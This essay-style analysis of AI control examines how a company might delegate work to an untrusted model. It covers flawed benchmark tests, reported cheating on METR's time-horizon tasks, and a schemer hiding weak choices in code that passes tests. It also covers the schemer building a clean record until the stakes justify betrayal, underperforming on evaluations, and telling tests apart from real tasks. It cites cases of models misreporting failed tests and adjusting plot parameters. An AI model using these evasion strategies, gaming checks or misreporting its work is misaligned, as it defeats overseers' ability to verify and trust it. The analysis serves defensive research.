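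Most of these flaws caused the tests to reject good work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name not given in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. These false alarms waste a company's money and may lead it to underestimate a model, but they don't let sabotage through.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review in which a researcher made the final judgement found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%.

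Some of these tasks had tests that covered too little and could pass an incomplete fix, which is the more dangerous flaw when the model is untrusted. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks). The cheaper AI-assisted review found fewer than half as many such tasks, 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30). Both reviews looked only at tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so more tasks could have this flaw.

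A company's own tests may have similar gaps. OpenAI says many of the flaws arose because developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change, rather than to define what any correct solution must do. Programmers commonly write tests this way, and it works reasonably well when the code comes from a colleague who wants the software to work.

### When the model can cheat

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had great difficulty with this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies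 that the task forbids.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

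A company that accepts whatever passes its tests counts cheating as success. It may believe the model can complete tasks many times longer than it can, and may accept code that doesn't do what the tests were meant to confirm. Even METR's lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected.

Testers can make cheating harder by putting the answers out of the model's reach. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running the benchmark without network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the project history on SWE-bench Pro. A company's new tasks usually have no published answer to copy, but the company still has to protect the tests.

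### Research that only experts can judge

Open-ended research can't be checked with hidden tests, because nobody can write down a correct answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge it instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

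They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a score of 1.

The agents did well on the parts that are easy to check. They fixed broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. But the reviewers objected to choices that can't be checked by rerunning the code. One agent looked for a way to detect when a model's data no longer resembles what it was trained on. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. The experiments could all be replicated, but they didn't support that conclusion, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

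Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so these were probably honest failures. They are worrying for a company with an untrusted model because a saboteur could produce much the same paper by testing an inconvenient idea weakly and reporting that the idea failed. Reviewers could not tell this from poor judgement.

Reviews by other AI systems were only partly useful. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

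Ordinary peer review isn't a reliable substitute. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. The reviews in their own study were probably better because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but each review took days. A company will seldom have such a reviewer, since it wouldn't usually delegate a question to an AI if its staff had just answered it.

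This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the same questions. Newer models may well do better, but that wouldn't necessarily make their research easier to check. In an online discussion of whether AI should take over alignment research, Wei Dai worries that even models that seem well aligned might fail at the hardest problems and produce solutions that only look good, both to people and to the models themselves. Such solutions would lack the obvious faults that made these two papers easy to reject.

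### Many outputs that pass the same check

Even an error-free check usually leaves some choices open. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls these choices free parameters. A model with hidden aims could meet every stated requirement and still use the free parameters to serve those aims.

Suppose a company asks its untrusted model to write a feature that lets customers reset a forgotten password by email. The tests confirm that the email arrives and that each reset link is unique, works only once and expires after an hour. Each link contains a secret code. The feature could generate this code with a random number generator designed for security, or calculate it from the request time. Both versions pass every test. But if the code is based on the request time, someone who knows the method could work out the link for another customer's account and take it over.

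The company can require the secure source and add a test for it, but other choices remain, such as how much the error messages reveal and how long the server keeps old links. With ten untested yes-or-no choices, 2^10, or 1,024, versions of the feature will pass. Adding a test for one of the choices reduces this to 512. If each choice has one safe option and one slightly weak one, only one of the original 1,024 versions is fully safe.

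A competent and honest programmer will choose the safe option most of the time without being told. Relying on that requires trust, which the company doesn't have in this model. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger in work that does its job but contains a hidden weakness. Because the work does its job, nobody has a reason to look further, and someone can exploit the weakness later.

Formal proofs are much safer to delegate than code because their free parameters matter less. A company that only wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept any valid proof, but programs that pass the same tests can differ in ways that matter a great deal.

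Stricter requirements leave the model less freedom. OpenAI rightly counted it as a flaw when benchmark tests demanded a particular function name, because the description hadn't mentioned it and the name didn't affect whether the fix worked. A company could deliberately restrict the model's choices in a similar way, by telling it which approved components to use and rejecting anything else. The company would lose some good solutions, including ones its staff hadn't thought of, and it would need to know which choices are dangerous. A security specialist could probably list most of them for a password reset, but nobody has such a list for a research plan. Pfau and Irving give the example of a model that offers sound advice on which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked.

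### Making the choice random

Pfau and Irving's remedy is to make the model choose unpredictably among good outputs, so that it can't steer the choice towards a hidden goal. Simply rewarding variety wouldn't work well, because a model could vary the names in its code and keep the weakness. They propose a training game between two AI players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly picks a description of outputs that will count as bad, such as "calculates codes from the clock".
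2. Alice, who can't see the description, writes an output.
3. If the output doesn't fit Bob's description, Alice wins.
4. If it does fit, Bob wins only if he can write an output that scores about as well and doesn't fit.

If Alice favoured one kind of output, Bob could learn to pick descriptions that fit it, so her best strategy is to spread her choices. Pfau and Irving argue that with unlimited computing power and outputs that are either good enough or not, the game settles with Alice choosing uniformly among the good enough ones. They then assume that near every harmful output there is a harmless one that scores about as well. For the clock-based code, this is the same program with a secure source. On that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs would be harmless.

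Being right half the time is a low standard for a password system. In the example with ten choices, choosing at random would get any one of them right half the time, but all ten only once in 1,024 tries. A commenter on the proposal objected that the game could even make a well-behaved model worse by pushing it to produce harmful outputs half the time. One reply in the game's defense was that harmful outputs are normally rare among the good ones, so choosing at random would nearly always be safe. That probably depends on the task, and the password example is set up so that weak options are common.

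The game is more promising as a way to stop a model from coordinating across many tasks. A model that has to choose at random can't reliably leave a series of small weaknesses that all serve the same purpose. According to the reply, the game needs a much stronger assumption for a single task where any weakness could be disastrous, and that assumption is doubtful for hidden weaknesses in code.

Pfau and Irving also don't know how well the game works when the players have limited computing power, as they always would. If Alice and Bob had the same hidden aims, they could cooperate instead of competing. The proposal included no experimental results. One suggested test is to train a model to write insecure code and see whether playing the game brings the rate of weaknesses in its code back to normal.

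The commenter would rather penalise a model for departing from what a skilled person would have written next, since sabotage would probably look odd by that standard. This directly discourages unusual choices instead of spreading them out. But it needs human work to imitate, and it may limit the model to roughly human ability, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

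## What good behaviour on low-stakes tasks shows about high-stakes ones

When a company has no good way to check a kind of work, it may want to rely on the model's record instead. For example, it might give harder tasks to a model that has formatted thousands of reports and proved hundreds of lemmas without any sign of sabotage, much as it would promote a dependable employee. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the model behaved well.

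### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 3,000 tasks and sabotages none of them. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of sabotaging each task, the probability of this record would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make the record even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the model's sabotage rate is about 0.1%. After n clean tasks, the bound is roughly 3/n.

That is useful for tasks with moderate stakes. In the earlier $200 example, it would allow tasks with up to $200,000 at stake to go unchecked. But the change to the permissions list required a chance below one in 50 million, and the model would need about 150 million clean tasks to support that.

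The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed any sabotage. If it notices only a tenth of it, then 3,000 tasks without a known problem support a bound of about 1%, not 0.1%. Low-stakes work often gets only a quick look, so the company could easily miss that much.

More fundamentally, the bound applies only to tasks of the same kind as those sampled. After 3,000 reports, the company knows a good deal about how the model formats reports. But its sample contains no high-stakes tasks, because the allocation rule kept them away from the model, and formatting another 30,000 reports wouldn't add any.

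### Why the model behaved well

A schemer would weigh what it could gain from sabotage against the trust it would lose if caught. Suppose it values the company's trust at 1,000 units and expects a 50% chance of detection. Sabotage then has to be worth more than 500 units to it. Mangling a table is worth almost nothing, while copying the model's weights might be worth far more than 500. The schemer would therefore format reports perfectly while it waited for a more valuable opportunity.

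Better checks on small tasks prevent sabotage, but they also make a clean record weaker evidence about the model's motives, because even a hostile model would behave well under them and wait for higher stakes. Promising harder tasks in return for a clean record has a similar effect, since it makes the company's trust more valuable to a hostile model.

An incoherent model has no such plan and misbehaves often, whatever the stakes, so its failures on low-stakes tasks are representative of its failures on high-stakes ones. A model with mixed dispositions fails only in certain contexts, which may not have come up in its low-stakes tasks.

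| Kind of model | Behaviour on low-stakes tasks | What 3,000 clean low-stakes tasks imply about high-stakes ones |
|---|---|---|
| Schemer | Works well, because sabotage would gain it little and might expose it | Almost nothing |
| Incoherent model | Misbehaves at about the same rate as on any other task | It probably misbehaves on fewer than 0.1% of them |
| Model with mixed dispositions | Works well outside certain contexts | Nothing about contexts that were missing from the record |

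For mixed dispositions, the company should count only the tasks in the context that worries it. If a model might behave badly whenever its work affects other AI systems, and 30 of the 3,000 tasks involved such work, the bound for that context is about 10%.

A company rarely knows which kind of model it has. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that the model is a schemer that never sabotages low-stakes tasks, a 10% chance that it is incoherent and misbehaves on 1% of all tasks, and an 80% chance that it is well behaved. If the model then completes 3,000 low-stakes tasks without misbehaving, the company can practically rule out incoherence, because an incoherent model would do this less than once in a trillion attempts. The chance that the model is a schemer rises from 10% to about 11%, because a schemer would have produced the same record as a well-behaved model. The total chance of a bad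 model has fallen from 20% to about 11%, but all of the remaining risk comes from a model that would wait for a high-stakes task.

### Reputation and betrayal

Sobel's (1985) economics paper, *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person with uncertain motives, when only actions can show reliability. The other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work. Sobel also describes when it is better for them to exploit that reputation. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend until a matter is important enough to justify losing the reputation.

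This argument assumes a hostile model that has lasting aims, cares about the future and understands what others will infer from its behaviour. It isn't clear that any current model meets all these conditions. Such a model wouldn't need memory between tasks, though, because every copy could follow the same policy of working well unless the stakes are high. Each copy would only need to recognise high stakes.

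A model that expects its developer to replace it next month has less reason to behave well while waiting for a bigger opportunity to misbehave, because it has little time left to benefit from being trusted. It might therefore act on a smaller opportunity, which could make the last weeks before its retirement the most dangerous.

A natural response to uncertain motives is to start small. The economist Joel Watson analysed this approach in papers published in 1999 and 2002, which Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) summarise in *Starting small to communicate*. Two players deal with each other repeatedly, and the stakes can change over time. One type of player prefers to betray their partner, which benefits the betrayer, hurts the partner and ends the relationship. The other type prefers to cooperate as long as their partner does. Watson shows that starting with small stakes can allow two cooperative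 players to cooperate forever.

Starting a model on low-stakes tasks appeals to a company because an early betrayal does little damage. But this helps only if a hostile model is impatient enough to betray early. Suppose its gain from betrayal is proportional to the stakes, and the company has a 20% chance of replacing it each month. If the stakes double every month, waiting a month multiplies its expected gain by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, so it waits. If they grow by only 10% a month, waiting multiplies the gain by 0.88, so it does better to betray at once. The company would therefore have to raise the stakes slowly, despite commercial pressure to go faster.

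The 2002 paper also assumes that the players commit to a schedule for the stakes, but a company with impatient customers may not keep to one. And in Watson's setting everyone notices a betrayal, whereas a company may mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug.

In their own model, Atakan and colleagues show how little a clean record may reveal. One party has information and the other acts on it. The acting party may have a hidden bias, much as a company's AI agent may. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both sides is to start small and raise the stakes. (When it is small, the stakes should shrink over time instead.)

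One example has ten decisions and a 90% chance that the acting party is biased. The stakes quadruple each time, so the last decision carries about 75% of the total. A biased party behaves perfectly on the first six decisions, which together carry only 0.4% of the stakes, so good behaviour on them doesn't change the 90% estimate. Good behaviour becomes informative only on later decisions, where a biased party would sometimes take the biased action. Even after nine flawless decisions, there is a 50% chance that the party is biased, and if it is, it will certainly take the biased action on the tenth.

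The stakes rise just fast enough that a biased party is indifferent between betraying now and waiting. The arrangement isn't designed to expose bias, since the other party would rather keep dealing with a biased party than find out. But a company that might lose its model's weights on the tenth decision would much rather learn on the first whether the model will betray it.

### Tests that could be real

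A schemer can wait for an important task before misbehaving only if it can tell which tasks are important. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what happens when it can't. A company puts an AI through N tests, each offering a good and a bad action, and then decides whether to deploy it on one real task with the same choice. The company erases the AI's memory between rounds and makes the tests look identical to the real task. An aligned AI always takes the good action. A misaligned AI gains R from taking the bad action on the real task, loses 1 from taking the good action there, and gets nothing if the company doesn't deploy it.

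Suppose the company deploys the AI only if it takes the good action in every test. A misaligned AI that always chooses the bad action never reaches the real task, and one that always chooses the good action reaches it only to do work it dislikes. It does best by choosing at random. Because it can't tell the rounds apart, it must use the same probability g of a good action every time. Its expected payoff is

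g^N × [R − (R + 1)g],

which is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the average payoff from the real task. This is highest when g = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

If R is 9, a misaligned AI passes all ten of ten tests about 13% of the time and all 50 of 50 tests about 0.2% of the time. It behaves better when there are more tests, raising g from 82% to 88%, but it also has more chances to reveal itself, and its chance of passing every test always falls as tests are added. With enough tests, the company can detect a misaligned AI almost every time.

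The arrangement also makes a misaligned AI behave better on the real task, but its share of good actions, g, can never exceed R/(R + 1), or 90% when R is 9. That could be enough for a low-stakes task. If the company loses 100 times as much from a bad action as it gains from a good one, it needs more than 99% good actions to break even. For high-stakes work, it should therefore use the tests to exclude misaligned models.

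Chen and colleagues show that the company can get a misaligned AI to behave well every time if the AI would rather do good work than not be deployed. Many misaligned AIs might have this preference, since an AI could want to be useful as well as to gain power.

The result depends most on making tests look real. Chen and colleagues show that detection can still work when the real task contains clues that it is real, even quite informative ones, provided each clue also appears reasonably often in the tests. A clue that appears only in the real task would let a misaligned AI pass every test and then misbehave. To test a model on the permissions list, a company might need a convincing copy of much of its infrastructure. This may not be hopeless, since some of the Claude models that reached real organisations in 2026 believed they were still in an exercise. But a company would need to produce that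 confusion reliably, and in tests rather than on real systems.

The company also has to recognise a bad action in a test, and Chen and colleagues doubt that it always could when the work involves long-term planning. They also assume that an aligned AI never takes a bad action, but real models make honest mistakes. If a well-meaning model fails 1% of tests by accident, only 37% of such models would pass 100 tests in a row. The company would have to tolerate a few failures or find out whether each was an accident, and either would make it easier for a saboteur to get away with bad actions.

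A misaligned AI may also be less careful if it expects the company to replace it with another model that shares its goals, because it would lose less by failing a test. Successive models from one developer could well share goals.

Erasing the model's memory between rounds matters a great deal. If the company chose the number of tests at random, an AI that remembered earlier rounds could still be uncertain whether it was being tested. But the company would have to commit to deploying the AI after that many tests, even if it knew that a misaligned AI would then misbehave. A sensible company would back out, and the AI would expect this, so the tests would be worthless. The memory requirement is fairly easy to meet for language models, because a developer can run many copies from the same starting point.

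The usefulness of evaluations also depends on how alignment varies with capability, according to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper on how evaluations should determine a model's permissions. In its deliberately simple setting, a model can hide an ability but can't fake one. If more capable models are better aligned, a company can do as well as if it knew each model's aims and abilities, because a badly aligned model can't pass the tests that earn wide permissions. If more capable models are worse aligned, the evaluation is useless, because a capable model with bad aims can underperform to get whatever permissions the company gives to weaker and safer ones. The company should then give every model the same permissions. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for future models.

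### Whether severity changes behaviour

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) directly tested whether a model behaves differently when the harm is worse. The study used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, the model could keep its assigned goal only by doing the harm. The harms ranged from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths.

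They first had the model compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. Then they presented each conflict as a choice between two answers and measured how strongly the model leaned towards each.

The model leaned more towards refusing as the harm got worse, and more towards doing the harm as the goal became more important. On conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had held back from the fit, severity alone explained about 30% of the variation, importance alone about 23%, and the two together about 56%. The effects were mostly additive, so an important goal pushed the model towards severe harms about as much as towards mild ones.

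A model might be more willing to do mild harm than severe harm, which is nearly the opposite of how a schemer would behave. If so, a clean record on small tasks is reassuring, because those are the tasks where the model was most likely to do harm. However, high-stakes tasks often have more important goals too. A model that would not deceive anyone to finish a report on time might do so to keep a hospital running.

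The model usually acted on its choices. After Jaipersaud and Creager inserted the harmful answer into the conversation, the model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after they inserted a refusal. But in this simple exercise, the model could only take the harmful action or refuse. They don't report the effect of severity for the more realistic tests, where the model worked as an agent with a simulated mailbox.

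Those tests do show that a low rate of harm can be misleading. Across 94 of the conflicts, the model did the harm in 45% of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to keep its goal, and in 25% when it had to work that out from messages it could already see. When it also had to find the messages, the rate fell to 2.8%. This is weak evidence of restraint, because 84% of those runs ended without the model either doing the harm or refusing, and about one in six of the rest ended in harm. A more capable model might reach the decision much more often, so a weak model's clean record may not carry over to its successor.

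Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is far weaker than the best current models, and a study of one model can't show how others behave. The conflicts also presented the harm openly, and a model hiding its aims could have chosen the answer it thought the researchers wanted.

### How current models misbehave

In spring 2026, AI safety researchers, some employed by AI companies, debated online whether current models scheme or misbehave in less strategic ways. The debate followed an essay arguing that models often oversell their work, play down problems and sometimes cheat without making this clear, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Training could explain this behaviour, because if a grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally, and work that only looks good usually takes less effort.

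An employee of one AI company replied that current models do not scheme or plan around their training, and generally admit mistakes when asked. The essay's author also considered scheming very unlikely in current models. He was less sure about the other claims, and thought some of OpenAI's models had reasoned about how their graders would score them.

The examples in the debate concern ordinary work. A programmer complained that several times a week Claude Opus 4.6 would break something and then claim that the failing test had failed before, usually without having checked. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, found that Claude had adjusted parameters in a paper they were writing to make the plots match. When he asked for a band showing the uncertainty in a result, Claude left out one source of variation because it judged the effect too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

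Another participant doubted that such lazy models could ever carry out a conspiracy. The author answered that models already try extremely hard on difficult tasks where success is fairly easy to measure, and that he was concerned about systems far more capable than today's.

This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Anthropic said its next model, Opus 4.7, had improved on many of these problems. The summer's break-ins came later and did far more damage than a misleading plot, but the companies explained that the models were trying to complete their tests, which fits the less strategic account.

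If that account is right, current models are closest to having mixed dispositions, and hard-to-check work brings out their bad behaviour. This is a problem for a company that relies on a clean record, because it gives its untrusted model tasks that are low-stakes or easy to check, and this kind of misbehaviour is least likely on the easily checked ones. Three thousand correct formal proofs would be very weak evidence of how honestly the model would report an experiment.

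### Evidence that could justify harder tasks

A company can give a model harder work if the evidence supports a low enough chance of sabotage on the new tasks, given their stakes. It doesn't need to show that the model is perfectly aligned. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that researchers have paid less attention to deciding when imperfect alignment is good enough than to shaping what AI systems value.

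The company could begin with low-stakes tasks that are hard to check, and have experts examine a random sample much more thoroughly than the stakes alone would justify. This would reveal, at little risk, the habits that the researchers described in the debate. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be fairly easy to judge in six months, so the company should keep adding results to the record after the work is finished.

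A schemer would still pass tests that gave it no convincing opportunity to do serious harm, so the company needs tests that include such opportunities, as in the analysis by Chen and colleagues. It could also give the model real high-stakes tasks while its staff do the same tasks separately, and use only the staff's work. The model should not know whether anyone will use its output, and it should have no access that would let it do harm directly. After 300 such tasks without sabotage, the upper bound on the sabotage rate would be about 1% for tasks of that kind, if the staff would have recognised sabotage when comparing the results.

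This takes a lot of staff time and may be slow. If one task in 1,000 is high-stakes, the company would need three million tasks to collect 3,000 high-stakes ones. It would save no labour on the high-stakes tasks in the meantime.

Evidence of a model's aims from sources other than its behaviour would help more, because a schemer couldn't produce it simply by waiting to misbehave. Bergemann and colleagues describe how a well-understood training procedure could narrow a company's uncertainty about a model's bias. But Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet have tools to infer a model's preferences in this much detail. Companies still rely on behavioural tests, which suggests that this is still largely true.

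For now, a good record can justify giving a model somewhat harder tasks of a familiar kind, and realistic tests can justify a larger step, but neither can justify tasks above the cap. The record also applies to only one version of a model, because further training may change its behaviour. Developers now release new models every few months, so a company may have to start again before it has collected enough evidence to give the old one harder tasks.

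## Giving high-stakes tasks to trusted models and humans

The proposal withholds some tasks from the untrusted model, however good its record is, and assigns them to a trusted model or to staff. This assumes that the company is right to trust the second model, and that this model and the staff can do the work well and have time for all of it.

### Models that seem too weak to sabotage

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to cause severe harm by scheming. The company claimed that to do so, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is an AI and can use facts about its own deployment. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

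In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on an external review of this argument. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

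The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, but the code went through a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed. A model too weak to plan a deception could do similar damage with similar access, so a company has to consider what a model can access before judging it too weak to be dangerous.

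This kind of trust is also temporary. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase the abilities whose absence made the model safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a similar argument from inability and expects to remove that argument from any future version.

### Models that have had more vetting

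A company can instead trust a capable model because people have examined it more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on an assessment of the model's alignment and partly on a claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. So the case for trusting a heavily vetted model may also depend on the model being too weak to undermine the vetting, and that case may also fail as models improve.

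METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The lack of major incidents is reasonable evidence against careless misbehaviour, but a schemer would also have behaved well during those weeks.

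Trust is a matter of degree. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum that runs from treating an AI as a worst-case schemer to deferring to it completely. A company might reasonably let a vetted model edit a permissions list but not decide which safety research to pursue.

### When honest mistakes cost more than sabotage

Suppose a company has to move its payroll system to a new server, and an uncaught failure would cost $500,000. The older, trusted model would cause such a failure by honest mistake 2% of the time, and the new, untrusted model only 0.2% of the time. But the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the new model would sabotage the job, and the company's checks would catch sabotage only half the time.

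| Expected loss from | Older, trusted model | New, untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Sabotage | $0 | $2,500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $3,500 |

The older model would reduce the company's expected losses from sabotage by $2,500 but increase its expected losses from mistakes by $9,000. The older model would be the better choice only if the chance of sabotage were above 3.6%.

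The example favors the untrusted model by assuming that a mistake and an act of sabotage do equal damage. A saboteur can aim for the worst possible outcome, while most mistakes do much less harm. If sabotage could expose every employee's bank details and cost $20 million, the expected loss from sabotage would be $100,000, and the older model would be a much better choice. This is a good reason to give the highest-stakes work to trusted models or humans even when they are less capable.

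But honest mistakes can also be disastrous. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses for the United Kingdom alone, above their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. If a task's stakes are above the company's cap and the older model is likely to get it wrong, the company should give the task to a competent person or leave it undone.

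### The capability that an older model gives up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks into a single capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Another of its analyses puts the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

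A company that uses only year-old models for its high-stakes work is therefore about 14 or 15 points behind. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best models took 21 months, until December 2024, to improve by that much.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 158 on the index, and Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, scores 143. Opus 4.8 wrote the two research papers that reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and Opus 4 would probably have struggled even with the parts that Opus 4.8 did well, such as running the experiments. The gap matters much less for a task like editing the permissions list. A company can't tell from the index how many of its tasks the gap matters for, so it has to try its older model on a sample of them.

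The gap stays roughly constant if the company replaces its trusted model every year. But if it trusts only models too weak to scheme, trusted models have a fixed capability ceiling, and the gap grows every year. With a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, which scores 126, the trusted model would have been 24 points behind the best model in August 2025 and 36 points behind in June 2026. If DeepMind was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ceiling is higher, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 17 to 19 points behind the best model in June 2026, depending on the Gemini version.

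A company could try to narrow the gap by distillation, training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), but the student may pick up the teacher's aims along with its abilities. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, using teachers that were good at mathematics and had a hidden preference for a particular animal, a stand-in for a hidden bad aim. Ordinary distillation passed on both the mathematical ability and the preference. When the researchers used fewer different examples and repeated each one more often, the student kept its gains in mathematics and picked up much less of the preference.

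A liking for owls is much milder than a plan to sabotage, so a truly harmful goal might transfer differently. If the student does become capable enough, the original problem also returns, because the student is no longer too weak to scheme.

### Concentrating the cost of safety

Trusted work is expensive, whether it involves heavy vetting, slower models or staff time. A company may still be able to afford it, even at an enormous cost per task, if it uses it only for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. People often object that a company that pays for such measures will lose business to one that doesn't, but Gooen answers that this assumes the company pays the extra cost on every task.

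Suppose all tasks normally cost the same, and the company gives a share f of them a treatment that costs 100 times as much. Its total bill is then

(1 − f) + 100f = 1 + 99f

times what it was. If f is 0.1%, the bill rises by about 10%. If f is 1%, it doubles.

The relevant share is that of all tasks the company treats as dangerous, including false alarms. In the earlier example of a million tasks, only 0.1% were high-stakes, but the judge sent 4,886, or nearly 0.5%, to trusted models and humans.

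| Share of tasks treated at 100 times the cost | Total bill compared with no treatment |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, with a perfect judge | 1.1 times |
| 0.49%, with a false alarm rate of 0.4% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2 times |
| 5% | 6 times |
| 8.6%, with auto mode's fast filter as the judge | 9.5 times |

High-stakes tasks may also be longer than ordinary ones. If each one normally costs ten times as much as an ordinary task, 0.1% of tasks make up about 1% of spending, and the company's bill almost doubles even with a perfect judge.

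Gooen acknowledges that risk might be spread too widely across tasks for anyone to isolate it, though he doesn't expect this. A commenter asked what he meant by the top few per cent of tasks, since companies already screen every request for dangerous use. Gooen replied that this screening mainly stops directly hazardous requests, such as how to build a bomb, while he meant work where reliability is especially important, such as changes to a live database.

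Gooen responds to the worry about spread-out risk by arguing that companies can design their work so that few steps are critical. At most companies, only a few trusted people have direct access to the bank account, and everyone else sends them requests. Similarly, an AI company could let its untrusted model propose changes to a server but allow only a trusted model or a person to apply them. Gooen suggests that certain decisions in AI development might one day be open only to specially vetted agents, perhaps with government approval.

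This seems right for payments, permissions and deployments, where the harm depends on one small step. It is less convincing for the safety experiment, where the danger is spread over many steps. The arithmetic also works only if the company can buy trustworthy work at 100 times the price. Paying more would get it more computing power, but if nobody knows how to make a very capable model trustworthy, the company would have to use people instead, and a larger computing budget doesn't increase the number of people available.

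### How much work people can take on

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues normally review before they are added.

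The company succeeded in raising monthly pull requests per active developer from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
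| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the rest of the extra work without comment.

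Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures would also miss most competent sabotage, since developers only undo a change after noticing something wrong with it.

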